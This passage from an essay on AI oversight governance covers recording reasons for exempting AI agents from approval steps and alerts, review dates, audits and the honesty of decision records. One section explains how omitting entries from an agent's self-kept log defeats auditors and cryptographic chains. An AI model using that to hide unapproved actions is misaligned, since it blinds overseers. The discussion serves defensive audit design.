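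There is rarely enough time for a full handover either. Chang's report appeared 15 days before the executive was due to leave, though OpenAI may have known earlier. Two working weeks come to about 80 hours, and the person leaving would have other things to finish. Half-hour conversations about 400 oversight decisions would take 200 hours. Covering the 40 most important decisions is feasible if someone has already identified them and a successor is available. When a reorganisation abolishes the post, there may be no successor yet.

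A company can manage a handover after losing a team only if it has prepared for the loss. At least one person outside the team should understand each serious exemption, perhaps a reviewer who has spent some months with the team on rotation. People who have moved elsewhere in the company can set aside an hour a week to answer questions, and a departing employee's contract could include a few paid days of consultation. Former employees who join a competitor will be much harder to consult, since both employers have reasons to limit what they discuss.

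These arrangements take more work than writing a page of text, and they still depend on particular people being willing and able to remember. The company should therefore write down the reason for any exemption that could cause serious harm when it grants the exemption, and use handovers to explain and correct that record. For lesser decisions, a shared routine and a colleague who remembers may well be enough, although the company should accept that it will sometimes lose the reason.

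## Attaching each reason to its safeguard, with a date for review

If a company records its reason for granting an exemption in a shared folder, the record helps only a successor who knows about the folder and thinks to look there. Supporters of a fourth view would instead put the reason beside the setting it explains, so that nobody can change the setting without seeing it. They would also add a date by which somebody must confirm that the reason still holds.

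### Putting the reason where people make the change

Many organisations keep settings in text files under version control, which stores every past version and who changed it. A person can explain a setting there in a comment on the line above, or in a commit message, the note that accompanies each saved change. The organisation can also require certain fields and reject any change that leaves them blank. For an alert that a monitor raises too often, the fields might read:

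> **Exemption:** Do not alert when the backup agent copies more than 10 GB between 1 and 3 a.m.
> **Reason:** The nightly backup always sets off this alert, and staff had started closing it without reading it.
> **Valid while:** The agent copies files only to our own storage.
> **Owner:** Head of infrastructure.
> **Review by:** 1 March. If nobody renews the exemption, the alert returns.

Anyone who wanted to extend this exemption to a second agent would have to read the condition first. But an engineer who moved the backups to an outside supplier might never open the file. The reason is recorded beside the setting, but the facts it depends on are often elsewhere. The database company would likewise have needed a second note in the script that loads tables into the copy.

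The best evidence for this view is indirect and comes from research on when people correct a text. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects. Context files are plain-text instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. When code moved and made a statement false, developers corrected it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit as the move. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024), a paper on code comments, cites a study of three open-source systems in which 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the related code change. It also cites a finding that developers rarely update existing comments when they change code. Together, these results suggest that people fix a text while they are changing the thing it describes, or probably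 not at all. None of the researchers compared reasons kept beside a setting with reasons filed elsewhere.

Ghimire and Damian also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and these fared worse than the locations. The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The rules often described the design a team wanted. Someone could likewise write beside an agent's settings that a person approves every external email when the settings don't require it, and only a test of the settings would reveal the error.

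Having a place to record reasons doesn't guarantee that anyone will write them. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of 22,854 popular code repositories in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason.

### How records decay

The most obvious cause of decay is that the facts change. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched project documentation for names of functions, variables and similar items that no longer existed in the code. Among the most popular projects on GitHub, 28.9% had at least one such name, and on average the names had been out of date for 4.7 years. Only 3.9% of all the references were outdated, so most of each document was probably still correct, but a few errors remained unmarked for years. The method finds only names that have vanished, so it would miss a sentence such as "the copy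 holds no personal data", which can become false without any name changing.

AI agents can make new mistakes by following outdated instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified one convention while the existing code used another. Two coding agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. One, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. When Xu and Wu added a sentence telling the agents to give existing code precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

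That remedy suits coding conventions but would be risky for safeguards. If the file requires a person's approval for deletions and the existing scripts skip that step, the error may be in the scripts. An agent that finds such a conflict should stop and report it.

Researchers disagree about how well people maintain these files. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had revised 67% of Claude Code context files in public repositories over several commits. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) found that files left unedited through more changes to the project did not contain more unresolved references, so a record's age seems a poor guide to whether it is still true.

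Records also lose information when their links break. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig found that half of the web addresses in US Supreme Court opinions, and more than 70% of those in the *Harvard Law Review* and other journals, no longer led to the information originally cited. *Perma* (2014) describes librarians who saved copies of online legal materials in 2007 and 2008; by 2013, 44% of the original addresses had stopped working. An oversight record that points to a chat thread or a dashboard could fail in the same way when the company changes its software. Copying the relevant figure or passage into the record takes a minute and avoids most of the problem.

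Readers can tell when a link is dead, but they may not notice that a linked page has changed. ABA Journal's *Link rot in SCOTUS decisions documented; half don't go to original material* reports that some links in the Supreme Court's opinions opened pages whose content had materially changed, sometimes with no note of the update. If an exemption cites "the data policy" and the link opens the current policy three years later, a successor may conclude that the people who granted the exemption ignored a rule that did not yet exist. The record should cite a dated version, which version control makes easy.

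Finally, a text can stay intact while readers lose the context they need to understand it. This is harder to measure, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) offers a hint. The paper studies nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that raise alerts about suspicious activity on computers. To check how the study's software had classified the changes, one researcher read 120 of them without the accompanying messages and tried to judge whether each had narrowed what a rule would catch. The researcher could not decide in 27 cases (22.5%), because judging those changes required knowledge of the systems on which the rules ran.

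### Written reasons at nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants have attached reasons to operating limits for decades. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, such as the highest permitted pressure in the reactor, the equipment that must be working, and how often staff must test it. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires the licence applicant to summarise the "bases or reasons" for these specifications, except the administrative ones. The bases are not legally part of the specifications, so they explain the limits without adding new ones. In the standard format, the bases use the same numbering as the limits, so an operator who questions a limit can easily find the accident analysis behind it.

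Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a plant alter equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis report without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but only if the change passes a series of tests. For example, the change must not require new technical specifications or cause more than a minimal increase in the likely frequency of accidents. Staff must record why the change passes. The plant must keep records of facility changes until its licence ends, and records of procedure changes for five years.

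An AI oversight team could adopt this arrangement with few changes. Before anyone changed a database, a tool or a model that an agent uses, they would check whether an exemption depended on it and write down the answer. Even an engineer who never opens the agent's settings would then learn about any exemption that depended on what they were changing.

Even so, many plants lost track of their design bases, meaning the functions each part must perform and the values its designers chose for it, such as a pump's minimum flow. A short explanation of a limit might survive without the calculations behind it. *Design basis reconstitution for an effective design control program* explains that the NRC had focused its design-basis reviews on plants about to receive operating licences. Incidents and inspections then revealed weak documentation and control of changes at older plants. The International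 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says that inadequate control of changes typically causes such losses, and that the vendors and designers who support a plant can also change substantially over its lifetime.

Many utilities began reconstructing the missing material in the 1980s and 1990s. NRC's *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* reports that they had no clear consensus on what to include, which documents they needed at a minimum, or how to handle the ones they could not find. In correspondence about the industry's guidelines, NRC staff set a practical goal of confidence that the existing plant matched its current design documents, with any deviations reconciled.

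That goal is more modest than recovering the original reasons. An engineer can calculate that a pump delivers enough water without learning why the designer chose it over others, and that calculation may be all the plant needs for safety. Similarly, a company that has lost the reason for an exemption can write a new justification from present facts. It should date the text and label it as a reconstruction so that later readers don't mistake it for the original reason.

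The IAEA describes reconstruction as costly and time-consuming. The Millstone plant in Connecticut gives a rough idea of how costly it could be. By the spring of 1996, all three of its reactors were shut, and the NRC had found that the plant departed from its own licensing documents. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. Poor management and the treatment of employees who raised concerns also prolonged the shutdown, so lost records account for only part of its cost. In October 1996, the NRC required every operator to explain why it had confidence in its design records.

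Unlike AI companies, nuclear plants have a regulator that inspects them and equipment that changes slowly. If their records decayed even so, an organisation that changes its agents' settings every week should expect its records to decay more, unless somebody has the job of checking them.

### Reasons in commit messages

Commit messages are the easiest way to attach a reason to a setting. Version control stores them automatically, and a successor can look up which commit last changed a given line. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) note in *CoMRAT* that research on the reasons in these messages remains limited, and the existing work suggests that practice varies a great deal.

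*Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) found some rationale in nearly all commit messages for the part of the kernel that closes programs when a computer runs out of memory. SigmaHQ's contributors write much less. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran searched the subject lines of 1,203 commits that had added an exclusion, which tells a rule not to raise an alert in a certain circumstance. They found words such as "false positive", "noisy" or "benign" in 30.9% of them, compared with 3.0% of unrelated changes. The true share with a reason must be higher, since people could have explained themselves in other words or in a comment beside the rule. But a successor who reads only "false positive" can see why the exclusion was added but not when it would stop being safe.

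One SigmaHQ contributor did better, explaining in a note beside an exclusion that the antivirus program's scheduled tasks disappear and return during upgrades, which had been setting off false alarms. A successor could check whether that still happens. But neither the rule nor its history included a condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

A commit message also becomes harder to find as people edit the file. If someone reformats a line, the latest commit message covers only the reformatting, and a reader has to search earlier commits for the original reason. It makes sense to put the condition that must remain true in a comment or a required field, where people will see it, and leave the fuller explanation in the commit message.

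### Warnings that developers chose to silence

The closest measured parallel to exempting an agent from an alert is silencing a warning from a static analyser, a program that checks code for likely mistakes without running it. A developer who disagrees with a warning can silence it with a comment called a suppression. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, examined all 1,873 suppressions in ten Python projects and found that 952 of them (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. Some had outlived the problem they concerned, and another 99 had stopped working because the analyser's makers had renamed the warning.

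A useless suppression can later hide new warnings. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that had later hidden at least 184 additional warnings, probably without anyone intending it. One, at the top of a file, at first hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person wrote the suppression and another made the later edit that it covered. The database exemption spread to new tables in the same way.

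Nobody has measured what share of all these suppressions came with an explanation. Hu and colleagues noticed early on that many commits gave no reason, so they turned to commits whose messages mentioned "lint", a common name for such analysers. They obtained a specific explanation for 77 (68%) of the 113 suppressions added in a sample of these commits. Developers recorded their reasons less often than that figure suggests, because the researchers chose commits that were likely to contain explanations and worked out some of the reasons themselves by reproducing the warnings. They also wrote to 35 developers, and 11 replied.

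A successor cannot safely guess the missing reasons. In *Quieting the Static* (2023), Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis classified samples of warning suppressions from Java projects and judged only 4–5% to be plain errors by the analyser. In roughly 30%, the warning was right and the developers had left the problem unfixed. Most of the other warnings did not matter where they appeared, such as in test code. Hu and colleagues put false positives at 34.4%, partly because they defined them more broadly. By either figure, a successor who assumed that a suppressed warning was a false alarm would usually be wrong.

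Exclusions also tend to stay in place. Over nine years, SigmaHQ's contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each removal. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated that 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. An exclusion that survived its first year had about a 96% chance (0.867 ÷ 0.899) of surviving the next two. Software identified the exclusions, and a manual check confirmed 83% of those it flagged.

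The importance of an exclusion made no detectable difference to whether it remained. When the affected rule was the only one in the collection covering a type of attack, 63 of 71 exclusions (89%) remained, compared with 86% of the rest. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people normally review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion removes that prompt. They did not test this explanation, but it would apply equally well to an agent's exemption from approval.

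Software can supply some of the missing reminders. Pylint, the analyser in Hu and colleagues' Python projects, can list useless suppressions, although this option is off by default. In *RFR*, a mailing-list message, Joelsson (2025) quotes a proposal to add a similar warning to the Java compiler. Microsoft (2025) has improved the tracking and justification of suppressions in its C++ analyser. An organisation that runs agents could count how many actions each exemption covered in the past month. An exemption that covered none is probably safe to withdraw, and a sudden jump in the count is a good reason to look at what the agent is now doing.

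### When nobody knows the reason

In 1929, the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first can explain what the fence was for. This principle, now called Chesterton's fence, guards against the common mistake of assuming there was no reason for something because one doesn't know the reason.

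A sunset clause gives a law or rule an end date, after which it lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. Those who want to keep the rule have to explain why, so a rule that nobody can explain lapses.

Each principle goes wrong if an organisation applies it to every oversight setting. When a safeguard lapses, the agent can act without a check that somebody once thought necessary, whereas a person goes back to checking when an exemption lapses. The sensible default therefore depends on whether the setting adds a check or removes one.

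| | Nobody knows the reason, and it stays | Nobody knows the reason, and it lapses | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, such as an approval step | Work stays slower, perhaps for nothing | The agent acts unchecked | Keep it until someone understands it |
| Exemption from a safeguard | The agent acts unchecked, perhaps on a false assumption | Reviewers get more work, and some tasks stop | Let it lapse after a warning |

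Removing an exemption restores an older safeguard that the organisation once had a reason for. Chesterton's principle is therefore a weaker argument than it may seem for keeping an exemption whose purpose has been forgotten, although the reason for the exemption could still turn out to be a good one.

If a company restores a silenced alert for two weeks, it will see how often the alert occurs and whether any instance matters. Removing a safeguard for two weeks teaches much less, because a safeguard against a rare disaster usually looks useless. If the safeguard is an approval step, a safer test is to leave it in place and record what the reviewers refuse. Even then, a year without a refusal would prove little about an event that happens once in ten years.

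The defaults in the table don't suit every exemption. Some exemptions improve safety, such as letting an agent disconnect a hacked computer at night without waiting for a person. Others spare reviewers many harmless requests. If fifty of these expired on the same morning, oversight could get worse. The organisation can spread out the dates, warn each owner a month ahead, and, when an exemption expires, check a sample of actions instead of requiring approval for every one.

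Keeping every unexplained safeguard forever also does harm, because it produces the fearful teams that Nygard described. A successor could limit the search for the original reason, perhaps to two days for an ordinary approval step, and then write a new assessment of what might happen without the safeguard. If the team decides to remove the step, it can do so first for the least dangerous actions and keep the old setting ready to restore.

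### Automatic renewal

An obvious objection to review dates is that busy people will renew everything. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the assumption behind an exemption fails at a random moment, the company reviews the exemption every *T* months, and each review has a probability *q* of noticing the failure. The next review comes *T*/2 months later on average, and every review that misses the problem adds another *T* months:

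*average delay before someone notices = T × (1/q − 1/2)*

| Time between reviews | Every review notices | Half of reviews notice | One review in ten notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 28.5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 9.5 years |
| 24 months | 12 months | 3 years | 19 years |

A careful yearly review catches the failure much sooner than a careless quarterly one. The formula also assumes that each review is a fresh attempt, so the delay could be far longer if reviewers copy the previous year's answer.

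No one has measured *q* for oversight decisions. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that it could be low, though the testers were making quick decisions rather than doing an annual review. Workload probably has a large effect on it. Reviewing 400 exemptions every three months, at half an hour each, would take 800 hours a year, and reviewers would soon start to skim. Reviewing only the 40 most serious ones once a year would take 20 hours.

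Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, and in 2006 the US Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, narrowed one of them in 2015, and let both lapse in 2020. Most of the powers outlasted their end dates, but the dates gave critics repeated chances to force a decision.

Hospital doctors often leave a urinary catheter in place after the patient has stopped needing it. In 2008, Mark Loeb and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 692 patients in Ontario that tested standing orders for nurses to remove the catheter once the patient no longer met certain criteria for keeping it. The orders reduced unnecessary catheter use by about 1.7 days per patient, although the rate of urinary infection was much the same. Because the orders made removal the default, a catheter no longer stayed in just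 because a doctor had forgotten it. As in the handover studies, though, staff saw the patients every day.

A written request for review is not enough without such a default. One SigmaHQ rule ignores every program in Windows' main program folders. A comment in the rule includes a request for users to replace this exclusion with a list of the exact programs they need to exclude. The broad exclusion had been in the shared rule for three and a half years when Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined it. They recommend expiry or review dates for exclusions but have not tested them.

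Review dates also work better alongside triggers like those IMDA recommends. Adding personal data to a database, for example, should prompt a review that day, even if the next scheduled one is ten months away. The scheduled review is then a backstop for changes nobody thought to monitor. Its form should have a blank field for a current fact, such as which tables the agent read last month. Reviewers have to open the log to fill that in, whereas they could tick "still valid" without checking anything.

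## Writing reasons that an outsider can challenge

A note beside a setting helps the engineer who opens the file to change it, but other people with a stake in the setting may never see that file. A customer may find out that an AI agent has read their medical details, or an auditor may doubt that the agent should ever have had an exemption. Supporters of a fifth view would write each record for such outsiders, who do not know the team, have no reason to trust it, and may want the decision reversed.

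Writing for an outsider changes what goes into the record. A colleague who reads that reviewers approved almost every query will probably assume that somebody looked into why, but a critic will ask who looked, what they found, and which rule makes a high approval rate a good enough reason to stop checking. A friendly successor needs the same answers but might not think to ask.

### The duty to give reasons

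Public bodies have long had to write down their reasons for critics to examine. *Article 296* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to state the reasons for its legal acts. American courts developed a related rule, whose leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had approved a plan to reorganise a utility company. Most owners of preferred shares could exchange them for shares in the new company, but managers who had bought such shares during the reorganisation had to give them up at cost plus interest. The SEC said it was only applying principles the courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The SEC then defended its order by citing its long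 experience with reorganisations. That might have been a good reason, but the Court would not uphold the order on it because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order.

In 1943, the U.S. Supreme Court said it would judge the SEC's decision only by the reasons the agency had actually used, though it did not require polished prose or any particular form of justification. The SEC then reconsidered the case, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in 1947.

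### Why the timing matters

In a later U.S. Supreme Court case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the disputed decision had been defended by a successor who inherited it. In September 2017, Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended a programme that gave some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. She ended it because the attorney general had concluded that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum defending the decision on the grounds that the programme was illegal, that it was at least legally doubtful, and that it was bad policy.

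The Court considered only the claim of illegality, because Duke's memorandum gave no other reason. It treated Nielsen's other arguments as post hoc rationalizations. Nielsen could have explained Duke's reason more fully, or made a new decision with reasons of her own, but she could not add new reasons to the old decision. If she could, the Court said, the people affected could not respond in time, nobody could be confident that the reasons were more than a convenient position for a lawsuit, and critics would have to answer reasons that kept changing.

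Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. According to the Federalist Society, he thought Nielsen's memorandum reasonably explained the decision and the Court should have focused on it. The government called a fresh decision a useless formality. That objection has some force for a national programme, where a new decision can take months, but less for a company, which can usually reissue an exemption in an afternoon. A successor at the database company who finds a better argument for the exemption could put it in a new, dated decision and leave the old record unchanged.

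Duke lost because she had not discussed one of her options. The attorney general had objected to benefits such as work permits, so Duke could have ended those and kept the protection from deportation. Her memorandum did not mention this option, or the plans people had made in reliance on the programme. The Court expected her to consider it because it was at the centre of the existing policy, though agencies need not examine every conceivable alternative. Exempting only listed tables was a similarly obvious alternative for the database company, and a critic would want to know why the company rejected it.

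European courts also normally require an institution to give its reasons at the same time as its decision. The Court of Justice explained in *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission* (2011) that people need the reasons to tell whether a decision may contain an error worth challenging. *Failure to state reasons* (2026), a legal newsletter from the staff union Union Syndicale, describes a January 2026 judgment about an EU agency that had refused to move an employee to a higher grade. The court annulled the refusal because the agency had never explained how his merits compared with those of colleagues it had moved up. An institution cannot supply missing reasons during a lawsuit, and contradictory or unintelligible reasons count as missing. It can add to inadequate reasons only in exceptional cases, such as a recruitment competition with too many candidates for individual explanations.

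None of this law binds a private company that exempts its own agent from approval. Even in public law, the American rule is unusual. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and that appeal courts may uphold a lower court's judgment even when its reasons were wrong. The stricter rule applies to agencies partly because the law leaves certain judgments to them alone. An oversight team has similar freedom within its company, which is a fair reason to borrow the rule.

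### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes turned these legal ideas into a test for a single record. He calls a record sufficient if it is truthful and lets a reader do four things with no help beyond the sources it refers to:

- **Explain** why the people responsible made the decision.
- **Bound** the decision, by working out what others may rely on it for.
- **Re-derive** the decision from the same material and rule, or see exactly why that is impossible.
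- **Challenge** the decision.

He then argues that the record must answer ten questions. To justify each one, he imagines a record that answers only the other nine and shows that a reader could no longer use it in at least one of these ways. The table gives the answers for the invented database exemption.

| Question | Needed to | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The head of infrastructure proposed that the agent could safely query the copy without approval |
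| Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | The high approval rate might reflect harmless queries or tired reviewers |
| What material did the decision-makers use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Three months of approval counts and a list of the copy's tables |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The security manager |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Policy allows exemptions for actions that cannot alter data or expose personal data |
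| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | No approval for read-only queries to this copy, for one year |
| What does the decision not establish? | Bound | That the agent may query other databases, or that large extractions are safe |
| What must stay true? | Bound, challenge | The copy holds no personal data |
| Can a reader re-derive the decision? | Re-derive | Partly; the manager's view that reviewing a sample would cost too much was a judgment |
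| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Anyone who finds personal data in the copy can write to the privacy officer |

An ordinary architecture decision record has no set place for several of these answers, including the limits of the decision. Asking what a decision does not establish helps prevent a common misreading. In Brandes's example, a team marked a label "accepted" and later readers took it to be true. Similarly, an engineer could read "exempt from approval" as "certified safe" and copy the exemption to a more sensitive database.

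One record is not enough to answer every criticism, though. In 2021, Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed a broader standard called reviewability. They divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what an organisation should record at each stage so that others can review the whole process. Suppose the database company had promised its customers, when it bought the agent, that a person would approve every query. A critic would find that promise in the commissioning papers, but even a perfect record of the exemption might not include it.

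### Form, content, truth and correctness

Brandes separates the ways a record can go wrong by what it takes to find the problem. *Conformance* means that the required fields exist, are filled in and do not contradict each other, which software can test. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. For example, a field that reads "conditions as appropriate" is filled in but too vague to use. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. The *merits* are whether the decision was right.

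A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it describes may still be bad. In *Cipeke v Commission*, an EU court similarly treated a complaint about missing or inadequate reasons as separate from a complaint that the reasons were wrong.

Brandes invented two records to show why the separation matters. The first concerned a rule that flags any change to a clinical trial's main outcome after enrollment has begun. The system had wrongly flagged a change made before enrollment began. The record passed every automatic check, but it listed the dates and the rule, so a reader who repeated the reasoning would reach a different answer and know where to object. In the second record, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement and removed the statement of remaining doubt. This record also passed every check, and a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with it, because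 only the voting platform's log would have shown that it was false.

Writing the reason on time does not prevent this. In 2018, the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court rejected that explanation as contrived in 2019. The judges could see the mismatch because they had other documents besides his memorandum. Those documents showed that Ross had wanted the question well before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

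### What Brandes found in real and invented records

Brandes had earlier designed a format for decision records, with a schema that lists the required fields in machine-readable form. To test what ordinary validation against the schema would catch, he made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. Validation caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had defects such as a blank answer, a missing specialist field, or a rule that relied on evidence not listed in the record. He designed three further checks to catch the remaining defects, and they caught all of them. The counts therefore illustrate what validation can detect but don't measure how often real records are defective.

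He also removed as much from the records as the schema allowed. In the emptiest valid version, all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were blank. It contained no claim, rule or way to object. Even the sample records that came with the format, which covered five areas of work, all gave the same generic text about how to challenge a decision.

Brandes tested the ten questions on a format he had not designed, the public database where online platforms file their statements of reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act. Using the database's 35 fields, a platform can fully answer four of the questions and partly answer two. There are no fields for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, and how to challenge it. The law does require platforms to tell the affected user about ways to appeal, but the public version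 has no field for that information.

He then read 25 real statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, the platform had not explained in words why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for that. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. The best statement named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts, and another admitted copying in a date so that the statement would upload.

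Brandes acknowledges the limits of this evidence. A language model graded the statements and he checked its grades, with no independent human coder. All but two of the statements came from a single day, in a database that held more than 4.7 billion. He wrote the ten questions with his own format in mind, and he has not tested whether readers of a sufficient record challenge decisions any better than readers of an ordinary one. Platforms also produce huge numbers of these statements, while an oversight team might write forty a year and could take more care. Still, the blank and copied entries are a reason for caution if an organisation plans to improve its records by adding compulsory fields.

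### A record kept by somebody else

If fidelity depends on outside evidence, it matters who keeps that evidence. Zhao and colleagues prove that a claim such as "a person approves every external email" is undecidable for an auditor who reads only a log from which the operator can omit entries. Suppose an agent sends three emails, two with approval and one without, and its operator leaves the unapproved one out of the log. The log is then identical to the one the agent would have produced by sending only the two approved emails. The auditor must reach the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict that the claim is true would be wrong in the first.

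Digital signatures can reveal that someone altered an entry, but not that someone failed to write one. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A cryptographic chain linking the entries exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

In the email example, a mail gateway run by another team would supply the missing entry if every email has to pass through it. If a complete list of approvals contains none for that email, the claim is false. One such email disproves the claim, but an auditor needs evidence about every email to support it. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the organisation to settle four things before anyone sees the results: the exact policy and version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule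 for reaching a verdict.

At the database company, the claim "the exemption has never exposed personal data" is too vague to check. A better version would be "Between January and June, no query by the maintenance agent returned data from a table that the privacy team's weekly scan had marked as personal." An auditor could check this by comparing the database server's log with the scan results, without relying on the agent's own log.

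The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and that the audited team cannot change it. Two teams that report to the same manager may not be independent enough. The proof is also about actions, and reasons are harder to record because objections don't all have to pass through one gateway. A company can partly make up for this by letting reviewers file their own objections where the deciding team cannot edit them. One dated objection would then disprove a claim that nobody disagreed, but an empty file would be weak evidence for that claim, since people may have objected aloud or kept quiet.

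### Whether scrutiny makes people less honest

The main objection to writing for critics is that people will protect themselves. They may leave out their doubts, describe every decision as unanimous, or settle the real question in unrecorded conversations. If so, the record would be easier to challenge but less accurate.

Chappidi and colleagues offer some evidence from 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They use "accountability capture" to mean the way organisations rearrange their work to produce the records that an accountability system requires, and the side effects of doing so. Of the 100, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 reported that employees had tried to evade or resist the record-keeping. In one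 account, people altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Nearly half said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives employees a reason to be careful about what they write.

The survey is a weak basis for general conclusions. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and relied on participants' own descriptions of their experience. Most had worked in their roles for five years or less. The records in question included customer data and usage logs as well as reasons, and someone who had seen one colleague dodge a form would have counted among the 23. The survey shows that evasion happens, but not how common it is or whether it affects written reasons more than other entries.

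Experiments give a better idea of when scrutiny helps. In 1989, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their thoughts on controversial political issues, and told some of them that they would have to justify their views to another person. Those who knew that person's politics tended to shift their stated opinions in the same direction. Those who did not know, and had not yet committed themselves to a view, thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections. People who had committed themselves before learning that they would have to justify their views mostly looked for ways to defend them. Ten years later, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability encourages open-minded thinking only under fairly specific conditions, including an audience that is well informed and cares more about how people decide than about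 the result.

This suggests telling the team, before it discusses an exemption, that an outsider will read its reasons. A team asked to justify its decision afterwards is more likely to just defend it. It is harder to keep the team from knowing what its audience wants, because at work everyone usually knows that the manager wants fewer delays and the auditor wants more checks.

A natural experiment involving real decisions also began in 1993, when members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. The committee agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found signs of conformity and better preparation among less experienced members, and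 judged that the better preparation mattered more. Both effects seem likely in an oversight team, although few exemptions will attract as much attention as an interest rate decision.

Fear of lawsuits can also stop people from writing things down. In 1995, the US Congress partly protected companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 technology and drug companies and found that, in the year after the change, more of them published forecasts and they published more forecasts overall. A doubt about an exemption is a kind of forecast. If the database company wrote that its reviewers might have stopped reading the requests, and a leak followed, a claimant's lawyer could use the sentence to show that the company knew of the risk. The same sentence might help the company show that it had taken the risk seriously, but a cautious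 lawyer may still advise leaving it out. No study has measured how often this happens with records of AI oversight.

### Keeping the doubts in the record

One remedy is to give dissenters a protected way to object. Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with an established position on a matter within the agency's mission. A panel reviews the disagreement, and includes a member from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Policy forbids retaliation. An AI oversight team could adopt a lighter version, in which a dissenter writes a paragraph and the person who grants the exemption must answer it but cannot edit it. Anonymity would add little in a team of five, because everyone could guess who wrote the paragraph.

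A company can also keep a full version for people who need to see it and a shorter one for everyone else. Such arrangements already exist for AI developers' risk reports. But whoever shortens the record may remove the parts a critic needs most, as the platforms' public statements show. The short version of an exemption should therefore keep at least the conditions that must stay true and an explanation of how to challenge it. A condition such as "Valid only while the copy holds no personal data" reveals very little, but an outsider can see from it exactly what to check.

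Restricting access to a document does not keep it out of court, however. American hospitals can share certain safety reports under a 2005 law that shields the reports from use in most lawsuits, but a company cannot give itself that protection. A company could also delay publication, as the Federal Reserve does. Five years would be far too long to withhold an exemption that might be dangerous today, though that delay might suit the names of those who disagreed.

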